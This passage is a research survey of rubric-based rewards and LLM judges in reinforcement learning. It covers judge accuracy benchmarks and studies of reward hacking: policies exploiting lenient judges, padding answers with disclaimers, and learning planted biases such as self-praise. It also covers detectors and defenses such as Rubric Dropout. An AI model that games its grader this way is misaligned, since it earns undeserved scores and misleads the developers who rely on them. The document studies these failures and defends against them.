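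Using a program doesn't make a criterion safe on its own. On the answers designed to fool the judge, the full method gave undeserved credit on 21.4% of the checkable criteria and 13.7% of the judged ones. The program compares values without error, but a language model still has to extract them, and it can supply a value that the answer never gave. (The two groups contain different criteria, so this doesn't show that programs make matters worse.)

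In the test with the image, a judge given the same image as the policy was more likely to credit answers with solutions they hadn't stated. A vision model that grades its own answers would therefore need to grade them without access to the image.

### How much RLR3 improved the policy

Yu and colleagues trained the policy on three public collections of image questions, once with ordinary verifiable rewards and once with RLR3. They kept only questions on which at least one of eight sample answers failed an essential criterion, leaving between 9,551 and 55,550 questions per collection. The scores are averages over 15 benchmarks covering mathematics, counting, charts, documents and general questions about images.

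| Training questions | Verifiable rewards | RLR3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 | 1.3 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 | 1.7 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 | 0.8 |

The starting model averaged 73.5, and the best RLR3 policy gained 4.7 points, compared with 3.9 for ordinary verifiable rewards on the same questions. With the DeepVision questions, RLR3 did better than verifiable rewards on nine benchmarks and worse on six. It scored 5.7 points higher on MathVerse but 3.6 lower on DynaMath, though both test mathematics.

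The researchers saved the policy every 100 steps for 1,000 steps and reported the version with the best average on these same 15 benchmarks, which makes every trained policy's score somewhat optimistic. This doesn't obviously favor RLR3, because the policies trained on verifiable rewards were more likely to get worse late in training and so had more to gain from the choice of an earlier version.

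RLR3 adds criteria, changes how they combine into a reward and uses a trained judge, so the difference between the two methods can't be credited to rubrics alone. Yu and colleagues' results show RLR3's largest advantage on OpenMMR, although they write that the advantage was smallest there and suggest that rubrics are hard to write for OpenMMR's visual puzzles.

### What developers report about their judges

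Other developers used trained judges without necessarily giving them rubrics. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia used GRPO to train a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge. It reads a conversation and two replies, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness, and ranks them. Nvidia chose a generative judge because earlier research found that such judges generalize better than Bradley-Terry models and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar judge.

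Nvidia's June 2026 account of Nemotron 3 Ultra describes a judge model that grades answers by the developer's written principles, or by general helpfulness and quality when there are none. Given several principles, the judge scores and ranks two answers on each one, then judges them overall. Only the overall scores become the reward. After each round of training, Nvidia looked for weaknesses in the model being trained and collected data to address them. The company could then change the principles without retraining the judge. Nvidia says that generative judges reduce reward hacking but that "substantial failure cases still remain".

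Z.ai combined several kinds of reward. *GLM-4.5* (2025) lists fixed rules, a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. For GLM-5, the company used rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models together because each has a different weakness. Rules are precise but cover little. In Z.ai's experience, outcome reward models give steadier scores than generative ones but are easier for a policy to exploit.

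*AgentOmnia* (2026), which concerns models that carry out long tasks with tools, describes both general and task-specific rubrics. It converts each rubric reward to 0 or 1, which removes the partial credit that makes rubrics informative when every answer is flawed. Moonshot, by contrast, wanted finely graded scores in K2.5. *AgentOmnia* also identifies generative judging time as a main bottleneck in training.

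The table covers only the reports discussed in this section. It omits Alibaba's own Qwen reports as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so it can't show how common rubric judges are across the industry. "Not mentioned" means that the developer's description of its rewards doesn't refer to rubrics or principles, though the developer may still have used them. Moonshot and DeepSeek have also released newer models than those listed. Moonshot's Kimi product site describes the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, and vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* is a guide to running a successor to V4.

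| Date | Developer and source | Source of the reward on open-ended tasks | Written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | Reward model trained on preferences and the reasoning behind them | Not mentioned |
| July 2025 | Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2 Technical Report* | The policy compares its own answers | Core, prescriptive and human-written rubrics |
| August 2025 | Z.ai, *GLM-4.5* | Rules, a trained reward model and a critique model | Not mentioned |
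| December 2025 | Nvidia, *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Separate judge trained with GRPO | Not mentioned |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI, *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* | Generative reward models, including for agents | Several alternative rubrics |
| February 2026 | Z.ai, *GLM-5* | Rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models | Not mentioned |
| March 2026 | Nvidia, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Separate judge, similar to Nemotron 3 Nano's | Not mentioned |
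| April 2026 | DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4* | The policy also serves as a trained judge | "Rubric-guided" data, with no examples |
| May 2026 | Huawei, Yu and colleagues | Programs and a separate trained judge | A rubric for every question |
| June 2026 | Nvidia, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Separate judge trained from the Ultra model | Optional principles |
| July 2026 | Developer not named, *AgentOmnia* | Rules, rubric scoring or both | General and task-specific rubrics |

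## 2026: how often rubric judges are wrong

Developers who trained models on rubric scores rarely published how accurate their judges were. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, but that test covered single replies to medical questions. By 2026, the models being trained were writing long research reports and working through code repositories, so judges had to find evidence in much longer texts.

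### Single criteria in long reports and coding sessions

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, introduced RuVerBench to test how reliably models judge rubric criteria. It has 2,458 cases, each with a model's output, one criterion, and a human label for whether the output meets it. Deep research, where a model searches for sources and writes a report, accounts for 1,615 cases, and agentic coding, where a model edits software using tools, accounts for 843. The reports average about 7,100 tokens. In the coding cases, the judge reads the whole record of what the model did, which averages 49,400 tokens.

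Two groups of annotators independently labeled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. They had already dropped about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" information with no date given. Rubrics that a model writes in bulk for training may be harder to apply than the criteria that remained.

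Peng and colleagues scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which, like the macro-F1 used for HealthBench, doesn't reward a judge for always giving the more common verdict:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{\text{met}} + s_{\text{unmet}})$$

Here $s_{\text{met}}$ is the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met, and $s_{\text{unmet}}$ is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. If 80% of the criteria are met, a judge that always answers "met" has an ordinary accuracy of 80% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers calculated balanced accuracy for four kinds of criterion in each field and averaged the results. For each field, the table gives the median score of the 18 judges they tested and the best judge's score.

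| Kind of criterion | Median judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: format | 93.8 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| Research: numbers and dates | 90.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| Research: facts | 88.9 | 93.8 | 91.0 |
| Research: logic | 86.9 | 95.7 | 86.4 |
| **Research, overall** | 90.0 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
| Coding: requested outcome | 81.5 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| Coding: planning | 81.1 | 83.7 | 92.6 |
| Coding: use of tools | 76.4 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
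| Coding: system and project rules | 76.3 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| **Coding, overall** | 79.3 | 86.5 | 89.4 |

The human annotators scored 94.5 on research and 90.5 on coding against the final labels, about the same as the best judge in each field. The typical judge was much worse at coding, and the drop was largest for small models, which researchers often use as judges in training because they are cheap. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 88.1 on research and 71.6 on coding.

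Even a judge that grades most criteria correctly will make at least one mistake on many rubrics. A judge that is right on 90% of criteria would grade all ten items of a rubric correctly only about 35% of the time, if its errors are independent.

### What the judges got wrong

The typical judge had the most trouble with facts and logic in research, and with tool use and rules in coding. To check a rule about tools, for example, a judge may have to inspect every tool call in a long session. The best judges didn't share all of these weaknesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro's highest research score was on logic.

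One kind of mistake is to judge something other than the criterion. In a condensed example from Peng and colleagues, a coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or keys, and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a key, the assistant refuses and cites the rule by name. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions, but the judge answers yes because the assistant kept the key secret.

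When the researchers read the wrong verdicts, they found two main patterns. Judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole criterion, and sometimes added requirements of their own, such as particular wording. A judge's strictness also depended on the field. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding, where it often treated optional steps as required, but lenient about research reports.

The judge's instructions made a large difference in coding. In a test on a fifth of the cases, requiring explicit and complete evidence raised the score of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge by 11.8 points but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2. Asking one judge several times and taking the majority verdict also helped, but nearly all of the gain came from the first three to five votes, and more votes cannot correct a mistake the judge makes every time.

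### Cheap classifiers against language models

In September and October 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether a judge needs to generate text. They compared two commercial classifiers, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with low-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The classifiers return only a probability for each permitted answer. The comparison used 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion in nine test sets, which included chemistry answers, HealthBench replies, dialogues and essays by people learning English.

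With one criterion per request, the language models cost between 29 and 325 times as much as Jev, and between 32 and 357 times as much as Decider. They were not consistently more accurate. Jev was clearly better than the language model in four of its 27 comparisons (three models on nine test sets) and clearly worse in four. Decider was clearly better in eight of its 27 and clearly worse in five. The other comparisons showed no clear difference, but many had too little data to show that the judges were equally good.

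None of the judges reproduced the human labels closely. The best judge on HealthBench, Google's model, agreed with the majority of physicians on 79.6% of the pairs. On the essays, which raters had graded from 1 to 5, the same model gave the exact grade only 29.8% of the time. One version of Decider did so 51.0% of the time, about as often as a single human rater.

All three language models graded the essays too low, by 0.8 to 1.3 levels on average. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, such as grading learners against other learners. The researchers' own wording may have contributed, because it described the top level of every trait as "native-like facility". They didn't rerun the test with different wording, so the cause is uncertain.

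### Grading the whole rubric in one request

Giving a judge all the criteria at once changed many verdicts without making the judge much better or worse. Verdicts from whole-rubric requests differed from those made with a separate request for each criterion on 24.3% of pairs for OpenAI's model, 11.6% for Google's and 22.6% for DeepSeek's. But when the researchers repeated identical whole-rubric requests on a sample, 13.8%, 7.4% and 12.1% of the verdicts also changed, so roughly half of the apparent effect of the grading method is ordinary inconsistency.

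Accuracy changed clearly in only four of 27 comparisons. It rose by about six points on the essays for two of the models and fell by about five points in the other two cases. Results from one grading method can therefore hide many changes in individual verdicts. These changes matter more for GRPO than for a benchmark average because GRPO compares particular answers.

RuVerBench gives a stronger reason to judge coding criteria separately. In coding, every judge that Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy when a request contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes were small, with both gains and losses. The coding records are many times longer than the texts in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, so a judge has more evidence to find for each additional criterion.

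### Why three judges did no better than the best one

Using a panel of judges can make verdicts more reliable, but only if the judges don't all make the same errors. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no criteria. A majority vote is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if their errors are identical.

The median verdict of Rao and Callison-Burch's three language models did not beat the most accurate single judge on any test set, and on the essays it trailed by 12.8 points. Google's model was the most accurate there, but the other two graded even more harshly and usually outvoted it. The comparison favors the single judge somewhat, because the researchers used the same data to pick the best one. A panel may still give some protection to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. On HealthBench, the median was right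 about 77% of the time, compared with an average of about 75% for the three models and 79.6% for the best.

Shared errors explain why the panel added so little. For 84 of Jev's most confident mistakes on graded scales, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Human raters had often disagreed about these pairs, so some of the "mistakes" may be defensible. Disagreement can't fully explain the overlap, though, because the same pattern appeared on HealthBench, where physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12 confident mistakes sampled. The language models repeated Jev's answer there in 32 of 36 verdicts, against 10 expected.

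For the same reason, letting Jev decide the easy cases and sending the uncertain ones to a language model added little accuracy. With thresholds chosen on separate data, this gained at most 1.5 points over the best single judge. But it could match the best language model for less than half the cost on most test sets.

The results from RuVerBench seem more favorable to panels. The average overlap between the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 was only 16.1% in research and 20.6% in coding. RuVerBench had clearer criteria and stronger judges, which may have left fewer errors to share. But the errors may still not be independent. If overlap means the share of two judges' combined errors that both make, two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would overlap by only about 4%. A panel of these judges might therefore help, but less than the simple calculation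 suggests. A developer can measure the benefit by testing the panel on labeled cases before paying for three judges.

### Judges that preferred the model's writing

The judges in these studies applied criteria that people had written or approved. When a model also writes the criteria, it can leave out what makes an answer good. Meta presented evidence of this in September 2026 and published the full study a month later. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the introduction, from good computer science papers and had a language model write a replacement of about the same length. They then asked judges to compare the replacement with the original.

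Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 took turns as writer and judge. The judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the pairing, when asked only which version was better, with the order reversed to cancel position bias. Meta then had GPT-5.6 design a procedure for writing a rubric for each section. The model's version scored higher every time with those rubrics.

The early rubrics that Meta examined listed claims, methods and results that the section should mention. An introduction that summarized the whole paper could meet nearly all of these criteria, while the author's version lost points for omitting details that the author had deliberately left for later. Long checklists generally carry this risk because they rarely include a criterion for leaving something out.

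In this test, Meta's researchers assumed that the published section was better than the model's version. This is reasonable for carefully selected papers, but they didn't report a blind comparison of the two by independent experts. Some of the judges' preferences for the model's version could have been right.

### Learning criteria from expert writing

Meta's remedy was to change the instructions for writing rubrics until the resulting rubrics favored the experts. The first experiment used 52 sections, from eight papers for training and five for validation:

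1. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, writes a rubric for each missing section, without seeing the original, and then uses it to score both the original and a model's version.
2. Another model, Kimi K2.6, reads the current instructions, the average gap between human and model scores, and the cases in which the model's version won.
3. Kimi K2.6 revises the instructions to widen the gap for reasons of real quality rather than superficial signs of who wrote the text. A length limit keeps it from simply adding more criteria.

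On the validation papers, the originals started 4.2 points behind and were 2.76 points ahead at the best of seven rounds. The revised rubrics rewarded sections that kept to their own purpose, chose details carefully and used few words. Five papers is a small sample, especially since the researchers also used them to choose the best round.

Li and colleagues at Meta then used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B with these rubrics. On a scale where the human originals score 10, its score rose from 8.1 to 9.6 for paper sections and from 2.8 to 8.2 for continuing stories. For Wikipedia sections, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. They suspect that the training judge was too weak for that task.

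All of these scores come from Meta's own rubrics, and there is much less evidence from human readers. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's paper sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. They made all 38 judgments themselves, and 18 concerned sections of their own papers. They compared the trained model only with the untrained one, not with expert writing or stronger models. They describe these studies as small and preliminary. But one of them, Jason Weston, announced the work with "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). "Slop" is a common name for fluent but poor AI writing.

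### How a judge's error becomes an incentive

Whether a judge's errors do much harm in training depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose first that they are random. The judge misses a met criterion with probability $m$ and wrongly credits an unmet one with probability $f$, whatever else the answer contains. An answer that meets the criterion then gets an average verdict of $1-m$, and one that doesn't gets $f$. The difference is

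$$(1-m)-f = 2B-1$$

where $B$ is the judge's balanced accuracy. A judge at 90% preserves 80% of the true difference between good and bad answers, and a judge at 79%, the median for coding, preserves about 58%. Better answers still score higher on average, so random errors mostly slow training down, and a developer can compensate with more answers or repeated votes.

A systematic error recurs whenever an answer has a certain feature. Some of these errors cancel out under GRPO. For example, marking every essay one level too low cancels out unless it leaves all the essays tied at the lowest level. Errors are dangerous when the judge favors some answers over others because of a feature that the policy can produce more often.

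In the fever example, naming the warning signs of serious illness was worth 10 of the 30 points. Suppose the judge also gives those points for the advice to "watch for anything unusual", and that 2% of the starting model's answers give this advice instead of the warning signs. In an evaluation, this mistake raises the average score by less than one point out of 100.

Training makes the mistake more common. Under the exponential formula in *Chasing the Tail*, with $\beta = 0.1$, an extra third of the total reward makes an answer 28 times as probable relative to the others. If the answers otherwise earn equal rewards, the vague advice appears in 36% of them after training. The judge is as accurate on each answer as before, but the policy has learned to write answers that the judge grades wrongly. Repeated votes from the same judge would give the same result, and a panel would help only if enough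 of its members rejected the vague advice.

Meta's training runs had a similar result. After the first round, the policy's paper sections scored 11.0 on the rubrics used in training, higher than the human originals. They scored 7.0 on a second set of rubrics, which the researchers designed to expose the policy's remaining faults, compared with 10.4 for the untrained model. Another round of training with both sets brought the second score back up to the untrained model's level.

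The story-writing policy's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories, and its rubrics did not detect the change. When Li and colleagues added a program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation, the average fell to 20 words. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without the program.

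## 2026: models that learn to satisfy the rubric instead of the task

Meta's paper-writing policy outscored human authors on its training rubrics while getting worse on a second set of rubrics. This can happen because the judge credits criteria that the answers don't meet, or because it applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves out something important. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published experiments that measured these two causes separately.

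### Choosing a weak judge and a strong one

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. To choose the training judges, they had several models grade the untrained policy's answers to 2,000 of these prompts, then compared each model's verdicts with the majority vote of a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All figures are percentages of the criteria graded.

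| Judge | Agrees with panel, medicine | Agrees with panel, science | Wrongly credits, medicine | Wrongly credits, science | Wrongly rejects, medicine | Wrongly rejects, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
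| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Scale AI chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as the strong one. GPT-4o-mini was a realistic choice because it is cheap and Gunjal and colleagues had trained policies with it a year earlier. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked criteria as met more than four times as often as it wrongly marked them as unmet.

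There were four main training runs, one with each judge in each field. The panel also graded the policy's answers during training, but its verdicts never affected the reward.

### How much of the new credit was undeserved

When the training reward rises, some of the increase may be real improvement and some may be undeserved credit. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the policy every 25 steps on 300 prompts and looked only at criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, let $w_{i,k}$ be its weight. Let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the training judge credits it now but didn't at the previous test, and let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

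$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

Suppose that, in the fever example, the judge newly credits an answer for naming the warning signs (10 points) and for advising fluids (7 points). If the whole panel finds that the answer names no warning signs, the exploitation rate is 10/17, or 59%.

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so using a larger policy did not prevent the increase.

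The 65% rate covers only new credit, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's total score was undeserved. Real improvements also become rarer as training goes on, which would raise the rate somewhat even if the policy gained undeserved credit at a steady pace.

The policy trained with the weak medical judge improved overall. The panel gave it 24.6% of the available marks before training, 37.9% at step 250 and 36.0% at step 450. Its HealthBench score, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, rose from 21.4 to a peak of 29.3 at step 200, then slipped to 27.7. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 and stayed close to that level. With the weak judge, the second half of the run made the policy somewhat worse, but it kept most of its early gains.

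The panel makes mistakes too. In a separate test against medical and science experts, its members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, so it was roughly as accurate as the panel members checking it. Some of the credit counted as undeserved in the strong-judge runs may therefore be deserved. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only four to six points lower than GPT-OSS-120B. These tests used answers from older GPT-4 models that had never trained against either judge, and the scores were a poor guide to how differently the two judges would perform in training.

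### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations for each one and wrote a sentence on why the training judge had failed. The researchers grouped these sentences into three types, illustrated here with the fever question:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts some of them. An answer might advise fluids without explaining why they help, although the criterion requires both.
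- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers something the answer never says. An answer might mention dehydration, and the judge assumes that it recommended fluids.
- **Loose matches (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea or the right general topic, such as "watch for anything unusual" in place of the warning signs.

The judges already had instructions to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it. The weak judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions with both judges and throughout training. Rubric writers can prevent some of the first type by splitting multi-part criteria into separate ones.

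### A stopping signal that needs no judge

Checking every test answer with three leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. At each test, the policy writes ten answers to every prompt with the rubric included in its instructions. A program then calculates how probable the policy finds the same answers with the rubric and without it:

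$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[\ell_{\text{prompt}}(o_j) - \ell_{\text{rubric}}(o_j)\big]$$

Here $o_j$ is one of the $n$ answers, and $\ell$ is its average log-probability per token, given either the prompt alone or the prompt and the rubric. The gap is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. A gap of −0.2 means that a typical token is about 82% as probable without the rubric as with it. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without the rubric that it would write with it.

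In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then leveled off or reversed, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could use the peak as a signal to stop. Across the three policy sizes, stopping there would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% if the training reward had been used to decide when to stop. Stopping early would have improved these policies only slightly but saved a lot of computation.

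The gap can't be used to find omissions in the rubric, because it measures progress toward answers that satisfy the rubric. The policy could already produce such answers before training. With the medical rubric in its instructions, the untrained policy earned 75% of the marks from the panel, about twice as much as any trained version earned without it.

### Better rubric scores and worse answers

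To look for omissions, the researchers took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers to 500 prompts with those of the untrained model. The panel judged each pair twice. With the rubric, its members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. In the second case they also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

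| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. All four runs followed the same pattern, though a stronger judge helped. In science, the overall rating fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

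The rubrics are a likely explanation. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that those rewarding the inclusion of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those rewarding being correct or leaving something out carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine.

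RubricHub left out negative criteria because omitting them raised HealthBench scores. But HealthBench itself gives 76.1% of its weight to criteria that reward including content. On HealthBench prompts, the policy trained with the strong judge improved from 21.2 to 30.8 by the physicians' criteria, while its overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench is therefore a useful check on the judge but a weaker one on the rubrics, since it shares some of their bias toward long answers.

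The panel preferred the untrained model, but its instructions for judging without a rubric were to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which favored that model. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but no doctors compared the answers. The researchers also ran each setting only once and didn't retrain a policy with more penalties for errors, so they haven't proved that the missing penalties caused the decline. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the content criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed, so the policy apparently made more errors mainly because it said more.

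### CHERRL and judges with a planted bias

In ordinary training, it is hard to say when hacking begins because a real judge has many biases at once and nobody can observe an answer's true quality. In June 2026, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, described CHERRL, a test environment that adds a known bias to the judge. One judge scores the answer by the rubric as usual, and another checks for a chosen feature. The reward is

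$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The "clean" judge is still a language model with its own biases, but nobody has deliberately added one.

The team, led from Tsinghua University, planted four biases, one at a time, that rewarded particular words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise, or a fixed format. With each bias, they trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on instruction following and on HealthBench, for eight runs in total. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six runs. In the other two it never did, perhaps because it rarely produced the rewarded feature by chance.

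The researchers date the start of hacking to the first step at which the bonus raises the average reward by a set amount and the feature appears in a set share of the highest-scoring answers. Because any choice of thresholds is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result.

| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
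| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrase | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in successful and unsuccessful answers before hacking starts. It is 1 if the feature is equally common in both. A ratio of 0.53 would mean, for example, that 10% of successful answers contain self-praise compared with about 17% of unsuccessful ones.

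On both tasks, the policy took longer to exploit a bias with a lower odds ratio. GRPO reinforces whole answers, so a feature that often appears in good answers becomes more common as those answers are reinforced, and the policy then receives the bonus more often. When a feature appears mostly in bad answers, the bonus first has to outweigh their low scores. But there were only six runs, and the two where exploitation started latest both involved self-praise, so some other property of self-praise could explain the delay.

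How fast hacking spread once it began depended on a different factor, with slower spread when the rewarded behavior was harder for the policy to produce. In five of the runs, the feature became much more common within 100 steps. The exception was the format bias, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When the researchers simply asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

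In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training with the clean judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard, the chat benchmark, did not reveal the problem. Among policies trained on instruction following, the one that had learned self-praise scored 10.5 on it, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a planted bias. The benchmark's own judge may also give higher scores to self-praise.

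Because the researchers knew when the hacking started in each run, they could test detectors. Their best one is a language model that reads the prompts, answers and scores from a run, compares early answers with late ones, and narrows down when a trick appeared. Its estimates for the six runs were off by an average of 20 steps, and it cost about five cents per run. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps separately missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

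### Rubric Dropout

Most of the earlier defenses target a known weakness. Rubicon's anti-hacking rubric and DR Tulu's negative criteria fill gaps in a rubric after a person or another model has detected a trick. RLR3 reduces judge error by hiding reference values from the model that extracts answers. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a defense that doesn't require knowing the trick in advance.

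At each training step, a program ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria when it computes the reward, always keeping at least three. If $s_k$ is the judge's verdict on criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\,w_k\,s_k}{\sum_k m_k\,w_k}$$

The method uses the same random selection of criteria for every answer in a GRPO group, because otherwise the trainer would compare answers scored on different criteria. The judge still grades the full rubric in one request, so the method requires no extra grading.

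The idea is to make a trick that satisfies a single criterion less dependable. Let $u$ be an answer's lead over its group's average in weighted points, and let $\delta_k$ be its lead on criterion $k$ alone, so that $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion is left out independently with probability $f$, the lead has mean and variance

$$(1-f)\,u \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

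Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion and another leads by one point on each of ten criteria. If half the criteria are left out at random, both lead by 5 points on average. The first answer's lead is either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 5, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the broadly better answer gives a steadier signal. Yang and colleagues offer this as motivation, not as an established explanation. By the same arithmetic, dropout does little against a trick that satisfies many criteria at once, such as writing a much longer answer.

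They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded the policy on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, two benchmarks with different rubrics. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's HealthBench-Hard score peaked at about step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept climbing to 72%. The table gives Claude's scores for that policy size, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600.

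| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score at step 600 was 21.5 points below its peak without dropout and 16.4 points below with half the criteria left out. The peaks differed little. A developer who can test the policy with a strong judge and keep the best version would get 67.5% on ResearchQA without dropout, about ten points higher than the late scores with dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who has no reliable signal for when to stop.

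The medical gains are also uncertain. The largest, 3.0 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter policy that scored 26.2% with dropout and 23.2% without. A second run with the same dropout settings scored 23.1%, slightly below the run without dropout. Most of the other settings were run only once. The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is less likely to be due to chance because it is larger.

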